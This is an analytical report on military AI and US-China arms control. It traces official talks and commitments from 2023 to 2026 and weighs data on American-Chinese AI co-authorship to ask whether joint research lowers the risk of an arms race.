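# Military AI and arms control between rival powers: does joint scientific research lower the risk of an arms race?

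## Military AI, arms control and what rival governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese scientists publish research on artificial intelligence (AI) together while their governments compete to put AI to military use. Scholars, officials and scientists disagree about whether this joint research helps the two governments agree on rules for military AI, and whether it makes an arms race between them less likely or less dangerous. Some expect researchers who share methods and know one another to make it easier for their governments to agree. Others think that joint research mainly strengthens the rival's forces, or that governments follow their interests whatever the scientists do. The question applies to other rival powers too, but the United States and China are the main case because they lead the world in AI.

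### The terms

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, for any purpose. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, autonomous manoeuvre and ordinary office work among its uses. Examples include software that searches hours of drone video for vehicles, a program that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve, a drone that finds its own way after jamming cuts its radio link, and a system that orders spare parts before a truck breaks down. Most military AI is not an autonomous weapon, which the United Nations defines as a system that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A rule for one use does not necessarily apply to the others, so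 the phrase "an agreement on military AI" is unclear unless the use is specified.

Much of the underlying research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a method that helps a delivery robot cross a car park will also help an autonomous vehicle deliver ammunition.

An arms race is a contest in which each side builds up or deploys weapons faster because the other does. If two governments are each buying more AI for their own reasons, such as saving on staff, reassuring them about each other will not slow either down. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way of checking compliance, which specialists call verification. A standard example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missile and let each other's inspectors watch. A confidence-building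 measure is a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

Official talks, or Track I, are meetings between governments. In an expert dialogue, or Track II, scholars, scientists and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. If serving officials join them, the dialogue is called Track 1.5. Research exchange is broader and includes joint papers, conferences, visits, study abroad and shared data, most of which has nothing to do with diplomacy. The easiest part to count is co-authorship, meaning published papers whose authors work at institutions in two or more countries. These kinds of contact are easy to confuse. A paper on image recognition by authors in Beijing and Boston is research exchange but doesn't discuss arms policy.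 An expert dialogue on nuclear command may include nobody who has ever trained an AI model.

### From a joint paper to a safer rivalry

The hopeful view, that joint research lowers the risk of a race, is really a chain of five claims:

1. Joint papers create contact. The authors come to know each other, beyond swapping drafts by e-mail.
2. Contact creates shared knowledge and trust. The two groups describe the risks in the same terms and believe what the others tell them.
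3. The knowledge and trust reach officials. Political scientists call a group that manages this an epistemic community: a network of experts in several countries who share methods and beliefs about a problem and advise their governments on it.
4. Officials agree on norms, that is, on shared standards of conduct.
5. The norms lower the risk of a race, because armed forces change what they build, what they deploy or how they behave in a crisis.

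Splitting the claim into links makes it testable and shows how many things must hold for it to be true. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. But governments don't have to start with the first link. They can agree on norms without any help from scientists, so an agreement between two rivals doesn't prove that research exchange contributed to it.

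"Lower risk" can also mean two different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A race may become less likely because neither side feels pressed to match the other. Or it may become less dangerous because accidents and misreadings are rarer or easier to contain, even though both sides keep building at full speed. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's. A telephone line between the two commands would help a good deal with the collision, but it would give neither navy a reason to order fewer drone ships. Making a race less dangerous may even make it more likely, since a government that trusts its crisis line might deploy a new system sooner than it otherwise would.

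### The official record, 2023 to 2026

Governments' own dealings belong to the fourth link, where officials agree on norms. That history is short, so this section goes through it step by step. A written record matters at each step because either side can later dispute or reinterpret a promise that was only spoken.

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and decided that their governments should hold talks on AI. Each government recorded the decision in its own account of the meeting. In its account, the US government described the purpose of the talks only as addressing the risks of advanced AI and improving its safety.

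The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations issued no joint statement, but each government published a short summary. The United States reported that it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China reported that it had protested against American restrictions on its access to technology.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and made the most specific statement in the record. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout (the official summary of a meeting) that Lonergan quotes. China's account contained the same commitment. Both governments also wrote, more vaguely, that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control four months earlier, so the statement did not depend on good relations in every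 area. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats it as a product of the Geneva meeting, and CNAS describes a year of "grinding diplomacy" leading up to it. Expert dialogues were running at the same time, but neither account says they contributed.

The sentence covers only the final decision. It does not cover AI that sorts radar warnings or draws up the list of options a president sees. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, the newsletter reports. He wants the two governments to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risk, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. The CNAS analysts likewise want working-level experts to define human control in concrete terms. Both proposals imply that nobody has yet settled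 these details.

The official talks then stopped, and the next session came 28 months after Geneva. Donald Trump, who succeeded Biden in January 2025, met Xi in South Korea that October, and China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. According to CNAS, the two leaders did not discuss it in depth, and nothing had followed by early May 2026.

The two governments moved back towards talks when Trump visited Xi in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to establish a dialogue between governments. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), has passages on Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but none on AI. On the American side, the agreement appeared only in spoken remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who ranked upcoming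 talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the trip. He said the talks aimed to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, a concern more about terrorists and criminals than about the People's Liberation Army. Both governments' readouts used the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared them and concluded that the governments did not mean the same thing by it.

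The US-China channel reopened after two years of silence partly because of a product launch, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The American company Anthropic had released its model Mythos to a limited circle, and Lee argues that the model's skill at cyber operations made AI risk a practical problem rather than a routine diplomatic topic. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, but they came to worry that American firms would hold such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. If Lee is right, a shared fear prompted by a commercial release helped reopen the channel. She does not cite contact between laboratories as a cause.

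Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they were still only planned in July, as Asia Times (2026) noted. The delegations did not meet until the days before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, when they held talks in New York. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the exchange as part of consultations on the economy and trade in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the talks, and that China's commerce ministry confirmed the meeting as a first dialogue on AI. The Americans proposed at the meeting that each government notify the other of AI incidents relevant to national security.

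In public, Trump sounded opposed to international control of AI. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, and on the morning of the summit he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He also claimed that China shared his wish to leave the technology alone. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

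The written outcome went further than Trump's posts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, recorded on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day each government published a list of results. Item seven in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, sets the next exchange for November and provides for a communication channel for AI incidents. The parallel passage in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Lonergan quotes, is almost identical, so negotiators presumably agreed on the text together. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence"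 in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Neither AI passage mentions weapons or armed forces. The Chinese list ends with a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That promise does not mention AI.

The most recent step is Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. It is also the clearest example of a gap between what officials say and what governments put in writing. Back in Washington the next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed on military AI, the first such agreement since Lima. His words are quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.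 relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

Bessent's phrasing also shifts. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone picks a target, while the last would let a commander order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024. Agreeing on a written text would have meant choosing between these versions, and there is no sign of one yet. Trump and Xi have another chance to agree on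 one in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami.

### Why these steps are not arms control

The Lima statement comes closest, because it at least names a use of AI that both governments rule out. But it is a political declaration with no means of checking compliance, and it added no new commitment for the United States, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. It was a bigger change for China, which had made no equally plain public promise.

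The measures of September 2026 do not restrict any use of AI. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they include no enforcement or verification. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures. Bessent described a similar purpose in a speech on 10 November, saying the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com.

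The channel is unfinished even as a confidence-building measure. A week after that speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Its scope is also unclear. The American proposal in New York concerned national security incidents, while Bessent's later remarks concern serious incidents with either side's models. Depending on the interpretation, a chatbot that helps a criminal break into a bank might fall under the second description, and a drone that fires on the wrong ship might fall under neither.

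These measures can still be useful. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack, and a working channel is the obvious remedy. She calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps such as joint exercises, common terminology and technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI. The CNAS analysts, who want the United States to keep its military edge, reach a similar conclusion. They write that, at best, talks can stop AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders halt a slide into conflict. Such steps could make the arms race less dangerous, but neither Xiao nor the CNAS analysts expect them to end it.

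The two governments' promise to keep a human involved in military decisions leaves both free to build as much AI as they like. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. When Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and he saw no contradiction between the two.

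The official texts include no role for scientists, and the officials in charge come from finance and trade. This is only weak evidence against the view that joint research lowers the risk of an arms race, since governments rarely credit advisers in their official summaries, and an idea can pass through many people before a minister voices it. Researchers would be hard to do without on one agenda item. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, which Treasury officials cannot do on their own.

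### The wider setting

Other governments have been trying to write rules for military AI in larger groups, with inconsistent support from the United States and China. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023, where both countries endorsed the call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the closing document and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither did. All these texts are non-binding, so legal obligations cannot explain the refusals.

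At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its principles are voluntary. One is that forces should be able to switch off a system that starts to behave in unintended ways. By CNAS's count, 54 other countries supported the declaration by May 2026. China was not one of them, which limits the declaration's value for the US-China rivalry, the one that matters most for this report.

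The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only forum that could produce a binding treaty that includes all the large military powers. It is a UN agreement with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, a group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the technology.

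In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who plainly wanted a treaty, gives a detailed account of how the wording changed during the drafting in Geneva. The proposal started the week as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain. Overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding" elements. At about two in the morning the text still contained the verb "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

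The states adopted a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are fair, because the experts now have a text to produce, which they did not have before, but any single government can still stop it from becoming law. The result is discouraging for the idea that shared understanding leads to agreement. After a decade of meetings between technical and legal specialists in the same forum, the dispute in the final hours was over whether to negotiate at all.

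The United Nations also has a scientific body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its forty members come from many countries. The Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has served as its co-chair, spoke to the Security Council in September 2026 about keeping AI under human control. Of all the institutions in this field, the panel looks most like an official epistemic community. It can assess how well anyone is able to test or control an advanced model, and its findings may interest armies, but it can't assess weapons because the General Assembly confined its mandate to the non-military domain.

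## How much American and Chinese AI researchers still publish together

American and Chinese researchers still write many AI papers together. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted more than 46,000 AI papers with authors in both countries over a decade, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). No other pair of countries wrote as many. China's next most frequent partners, Britain and Australia, were far behind.

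Joint papers are a small share of the field. The magazine WIRED counted 141 papers with authors in both countries among the 5,290 at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, or about 3%. The Georgetown total averages roughly 4,600 joint papers a year, while Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 102,000 AI papers worldwide in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Those figures put joint papers at between 2% and 5% of the total, though this is only a rough check because the two databases define AI differently.

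Whether 3% is low depends on the comparison. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) traced more than 10,000 authors from the same NeurIPS meeting and found 41% of them working in China and 34% in the United States. If those authors chose partners at random, about 28% of two-author papers would have one author in each country. One would expect a lower share in practice, because researchers mostly write with people who work nearby. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that collaboration across all fields has stayed mainly domestic for decades in the six most research-active countries. A fairer baseline would be how many of each country's international papers one would expect it to write with the other.

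### Joint papers compared with chance

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, made this comparison with almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, taken from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. For each year, they built a network of countries and weighted the link between any two by the number of papers with authors in both.

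They then generated 500 random networks for the same year. In these, each country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of international papers, but its partners are assigned at random. The expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries is the pair's average across the 500 networks. They subtracted this expected number from the real one and divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies across the random networks. A score of zero means that two countries publish together about as often as they would by chance, and a negative score means that they do so less often.

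The adjustment matters because raw counts favour big countries. In 2021 researchers in Italy wrote 198 papers with colleagues in France, while researchers in Tunisia wrote 52. But French researchers took part in almost 15% of Tunisia's 352 international papers and 5% of Italy's 3,630, so collaboration with France matters more to Tunisia.

For the United States and China, the score was negative and fell further between 2000 and 2021. Their joint output rose steadily over the same years, and since 2008 they have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries. The score fell because the number of joint papers expected by chance rose faster than the actual number. The expected number is roughly the product of the two countries' totals of international papers, divided by the world total. If, to use invented figures, China's total grew tenfold, the American total threefold and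 the world total fourfold, chance would predict 7.5 times as many joint papers as before (10 × 3 ÷ 4). A fivefold rise in actual joint papers would then be a third short of what was needed to keep pace. Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern in how often researchers in the two countries cite each other.

They conclude that the two countries are "holding back on collaborations and knowledge exchanges". That wording implies an intention that the numbers don't show. The gap was already widening in the 2000s, long before the US government began the China Initiative, a programme of investigations into researchers with Chinese ties, in 2018. The same method also shows Britain, France, Germany and Italy drifting apart from one another, though they are not rivals in an arms race. Large research countries may need each other less as they grow. But size can't be the whole explanation, because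 Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States in these years while moving away from China.

### After 2021

The more recent evidence is more limited and harder to interpret. Joint American and Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but they grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate of the period. These figures come from Stanford's 2023 index. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites them in support of its own results.

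Li and her or his co-authors' data run further, to mid-2024, and cover 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences.

One measure of collaboration is the share of author pairs who work in different countries. A paper by four researchers in Beijing and one in Boston has ten pairs, four of them cross-border, so it scores 40%. In machine learning, the branch that includes NeurIPS, the cross-border share fell to about 5% in 2020–2024, well below every other branch of AI. Part of the general decline since the early 2010s may come from larger teams. If the Beijing group adds three more local authors, the paper is as international as before, but its score drops to 25%.

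Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between Washington and Beijing explain the fall in American-Chinese collaboration on machine learning. They point out that ties between the two countries make up about 8% of international collaboration in that field, compared with 12.4% across all five branches they studied. Those figures show that the share is low, but not that it has fallen. Missing data could produce a similar pattern. Li and colleagues took authors' affiliations from OpenAlex. Stanford HAI, using the same database, could not assign 39% of the AI papers of 2024 to any country, and attributes the sudden rise in that figure to changes in how the database records affiliations. Li and colleagues' list of the most-cited machine learning papers gives no institution for the lead author of the paper on PyTorch, one of the field's standard programming tools.

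China's own scientific growth may also explain the decline, since its scientists now have more good partners at home. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that the internationally co-authored share of China's papers fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields examined. The drop ranged from 2.7 percentage points in engineering to 17.3 in psychology. Restrictions aimed at sensitive technology should have hit engineering harder than psychology, so a fall in every field fits better with China's growth. It would also fit the closed borders of the pandemic or a general wariness of foreign partners, so the pattern doesn't rule out political causes. If Chinese researchers now need foreign partners less, lifting restrictions will not bring the old share back.

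The 2026 Stanford index gives national totals but no separate figure for joint American and Chinese papers. It credits each paper to every country that has an author on it. For the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, the ten leading countries and territories have 155 credits between them, including 46 for the United States and 41 for China. Many of the most influential papers must therefore have authors from more than one country, though the totals don't show which countries worked together. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024), an older study of five million AI papers, points to an advantage for this pair.

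### What the joint papers are about

Most of the joint work is ordinary computer science. Among the five branches that Li and colleagues compared, the American-Chinese share of international collaboration is highest, at about 15%, in web search and information retrieval, the research behind search engines and product recommendations.

Joint papers on AI safety, or how to keep AI systems from doing harm, are closer to the concerns of arms control. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, used the Georgetown data to count the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers. China overtook Britain as the most common source of these co-authors in 2017 and has stayed ahead since. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

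None of these counts has a category for military norms or arms control. Stanford HAI charts ten topics, from machine learning to robotics, and Li and colleagues drew only on technical conferences, where a paper on the rules of war would be out of place. The number of joint papers on military norms is therefore unknown, but it must be tiny compared with 46,000.

### What co-authorship misses

Databases assign a paper to a country by its authors' institutions. If a graduate of Peking University moves to Stanford and writes with an American colleague there, the paper counts as purely American. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) acknowledges this problem in its own data. This method hides a lot of contact between American and Chinese researchers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), studies of leading AI papers have found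 that researchers from China contribute at least as much to American output as researchers from the United States do.

The Carnegie Endowment found that in the NeurIPS sample for 2025, about 30 researchers with a first degree from China worked in the United States for every one with a first degree from the United States who worked in China. AlShebli and colleagues describe migration in both directions. Both findings can be true if many of those who move to China are Chinese researchers going home, since Carnegie classifies people by where they took their first degree. This explanation fits AlShebli and colleagues' finding that the great majority of movers in either direction have Asian ancestry. They also found that movers keep working with colleagues in the country they left, so migration produces some of the joint papers, as well as contact that no database records. It may produce fewer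 joint papers in future, because 69% of the NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked there in 2025, up from 57% in 2022.

Researchers can also learn from each other without meeting. Ish and colleagues compared the mix of AI topics in the two countries' papers up to 2018. China's mix in the 2000s resembled the American mix of the 1990s, and the two became much alike after 2010. Reading each other's papers may account for much of this similarity, but the reading is lopsided. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* shows that, across all fields, Chinese researchers have a much stronger tendency to cite American work than American researchers have to cite Chinese work. The imbalance is reversed in AI patents, where American filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings cite American ones far less, according to Stanford HAI.

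Researchers in the two countries also exchange knowledge through open model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, test it and build on it. Developers uploaded more than three times as many models to Hugging Face, the main public repository, in 2025 as in 2023. An American laboratory can download and study a Chinese model without contacting its developers, so it learns about the rival's technology without getting to know the rival's scientists.

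The most serious gap in the data is unpublished work. In the list that Stanford HAI uses, companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. Companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. Joint papers therefore mainly measure contact between universities, while the strongest models come from firms that disclose less each year. The databases also don't include classified military research.

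Mainly English-language databases also miss many papers written in Chinese. When Ish and colleagues searched for "machine learning" in 2019, they found 4,365 papers from China in one such database and 10,733 in a Chinese one. Papers in Chinese presumably have few American co-authors, so including them would make the joint share even smaller.

### Other rival pairs

The data of Gallo and colleagues stop just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Up to 2021, Russian AI research was moving closer to China's and, in one version of their calculation, away from American research.

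A rise in joint papers is clearly not a sign that a rivalry is easing. India and Taiwan both have hostile relations with Beijing. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in a border clash in 2020, and China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Yet between 2000 and 2021 the AI research of both moved closer to China's, measured against chance, and further from that of the United States. Relations might have been worse without those ties, but counting papers can't show whether they would have been.

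## The case that research exchange prepares the way for agreements

In its most cautious form, the hopeful view is that scientists can do much of the preparation for a deal before hostile governments are ready to negotiate, even though they can't talk those governments into one. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, makes this argument in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). He wants American and Chinese researchers to maintain a common vocabulary, joint findings and working relationships, so that "when political conditions shift, the groundwork will already be in place".

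Yaqi Li distinguishes between governments coordinating AI regulation, standards and enforcement, and experts jointly producing technical knowledge, definitions and risk assessments. He thinks cooperation between governments has broken down under Trump, but argues that experts worked together more over the same period. In March 2026, for instance, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the United States and China regulate the most advanced models.

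His evidence comes from a small group of people who study AI governance. It doesn't show that laboratory science is equally robust, and until at least 2021 the number of joint AI papers was falling further below what chance would predict. He also doubted that the Trump administration would agree to any official framework for AI cooperation, but the two presidents set one up within months of his essay. That supports his case only if the earlier research made the official dialogue easier to arrange, and Lizzi Lee attributes the channel's reopening to a commercial product launch.

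### Four ways contact could help

Negotiators need words that mean the same thing on both sides. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding show how much can depend on a term like "involved". Yaqi Li counts shared terms among the "epistemic preconditions" of policy, meaning what both governments must understand before they can coordinate. His main example is a glossary of AI terms by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) shows more clearly what such work could be used for. Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, suggests a template for messages during an AI incident, covering the time window, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who caused the incident, signs that someone has faked the data, and the steps taken to contain the problem. Duty officers on both sides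 could use the template only if their experts had already agreed on what counts as "confident".

Contact may also correct exaggerated guesses about what the other side can do. Qi describes how both governments fear falling behind and therefore spend more, and a government that can't see its rival's programme has to guess how far behind it is. During the Cold War, for example, a Pentagon publication claimed that a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan belonged to a secret Soviet counterpart of "Star Wars", President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield in space. In 1989 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov took an American group to see it. Two members of the group and a Soviet colleague describe the visit in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). The group found only low-powered lasers, and the operators said they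 had never managed to detect even a reflection from a satellite fitted with a special reflector.

Yaqi Li asks Washington to treat expert contact with China in the same spirit, "as intelligence, not concession". But the visitors to Sary Shagan saw the disputed lasers, whereas a joint paper on image recognition doesn't show its American authors a Chinese weapon. The visit also calmed fears because the lasers were weak. If they had been powerful, it would have given the Pentagon a reason to spend more.

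Personal ties can also outlast a political freeze. Governments suspend official talks to show displeasure, as China did with nuclear arms control in 2024, but privately funded scholars can keep meeting. Yaqi Li contrasts AI with climate policy, where cooperation between Washington and Beijing depended on presidents and their envoys and shrank when Trump withdrew his support in his first term. He adds that both countries are vulnerable to the same technical failures, and that experts have had to meet informally because no mature international body assesses AI risk. The UN's new scientific panel has begun to fill that gap, but it does not cover weapons.

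Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist, is secretary general of Pugwash, an organisation that has brought scientists from rival blocs together since 1957. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) reproduces part of a *Nature* feature, which reports that informal back channels of the kind American and Soviet scientists once had are now less active. In the feature, Hallberg says she is most worried by a tendency towards "competition instead of cooperation, in science and in international relations". She wrote about the role of scientists again in February 2026, after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired. In that article, introduced by Pugwash's *Scientists must step up to avert a nuclear breakout* (2026), she warned that the two countries were without such limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

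The best argument for keeping up contacts that seem to lead nowhere is that nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. Von Hippel (2013) recalls that the Americans who met Velikhov in 1983 and 1984 didn't know he was one of the advisers to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. A government that had cut off the contact in 1984 would never have known what it had lost. The argument is very hard to refute, because any contact that has produced nothing so far may still turn out to be useful.

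Finally, scientists can tell their own government that a limit would work. Officials have reason to doubt a rival who says so, and they can't easily judge the technical question themselves. Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, had both discussed arms control with senior American physicists before they advised the Soviet government. Studies that Sagdeev led recommended against copying Star Wars and proposed much cheaper countermeasures.

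In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research, alongside specialists in diplomacy. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, and they addressed the paper to one of the main machine learning conferences. They describe how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI has no equivalent test, because researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings and reach a verdict that experts in general would accept. As a result, nobody can check a promise that a military model won't escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz admit that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures as an interim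 tool.

Some people who hold this position also expect scientists to bring moral authority. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels puts his hopes in disinterested scientists with "the gravitas of knowing the technology from the inside". He was writing about a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which was held at a venue of the institute he co-founded. The researchers who met there helped create modern AI, but the people with inside knowledge of today's strongest models mostly work for the companies Gardels wants to restrain.

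### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, explains why a government at odds with its rival would listen to scientists, and most later writers start from his explanation. Haas argues that governments often don't know their interests on new and technical problems, whereas many theories of international relations assume that governments know their interests and pursue them. On these problems, governments turn to experts, and the experts' explanation of the problem shapes what the government decides it wants.

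Under Haas's demanding definition, the members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as good evidence, and a policy project. An invented example for military AI would be a group of Americans and Chinese who all regard accidental war as the worst outcome, believe that automated warning systems make it more likely, accept the same test of whether such a system is reliable, and work to keep untested systems away from nuclear command. The experts first interpret the problem for uncertain officials. Some of them then gain posts in ministries and advisory bodies, where their view becomes routine. Research exchange enters the theory because Haas names conferences, journals and research collaboration among the ways in which a national community can become an international one.

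The account depends on officials being uncertain. Haas notes that they often see how little they understand only after a crisis or shock. Cross reviewed two decades of case studies in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) and found support for this condition. She also reports that experts persuade more easily when they shape the opening terms of a debate than when they try to change a final decision. Military AI looks promising on both counts because the technology is new and governments have barely begun to write rules.

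But Haas means uncertainty that experts can address with information about how physical or social processes work, and he expressly excludes guesses about what others intend. An AI researcher can explain how a warning system might mistake a flock of birds for a missile, but has no special insight into whether Beijing would use its drones against Taiwan. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect agreements about accidents, which would make a race less dangerous, than agreements to build fewer weapons.

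The experts must also agree with one another. Cross suggests that a close-knit, united group will have more influence than a divided one. Shared training does not guarantee agreement. Barth (1998) describes how American and Soviet scientists argued in the late 1950s over whether a nuclear test ban could be monitored. They split along national lines over what the instruments could detect, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data. AI researchers have not yet faced serious pressure of this kind, because no government has asked them to certify a limit on weapons it wants to keep. Cross's review also finds that experts have more influence when they have respected quantitative data, but AI safety tests do not yet produce data with that standing.

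Access to decision-makers is another problem. Haas insists that a consensus does little unless the people who hold it gain some power inside the bureaucracy, and critics whom Cross discusses complain that scholars too often take such access for granted. Yaqi Li concedes much of this. In Washington, he writes, the people who attend dialogues with China and the people who brief Congress on AI move in largely separate professional circles. Chinese institutions are closer to the state, which gives their scholars a better hearing at home but leaves foreign partners unsure whether the analysis they hear is independent.

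A centralised state may be easier to influence if the right person is listening. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) finds that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989, when the Soviet system loosened, such advocates could campaign more freely but achieved less. If China resembles the earlier Soviet case, a few well-placed scientists could have great influence there, but they could lose it with a change of personnel.

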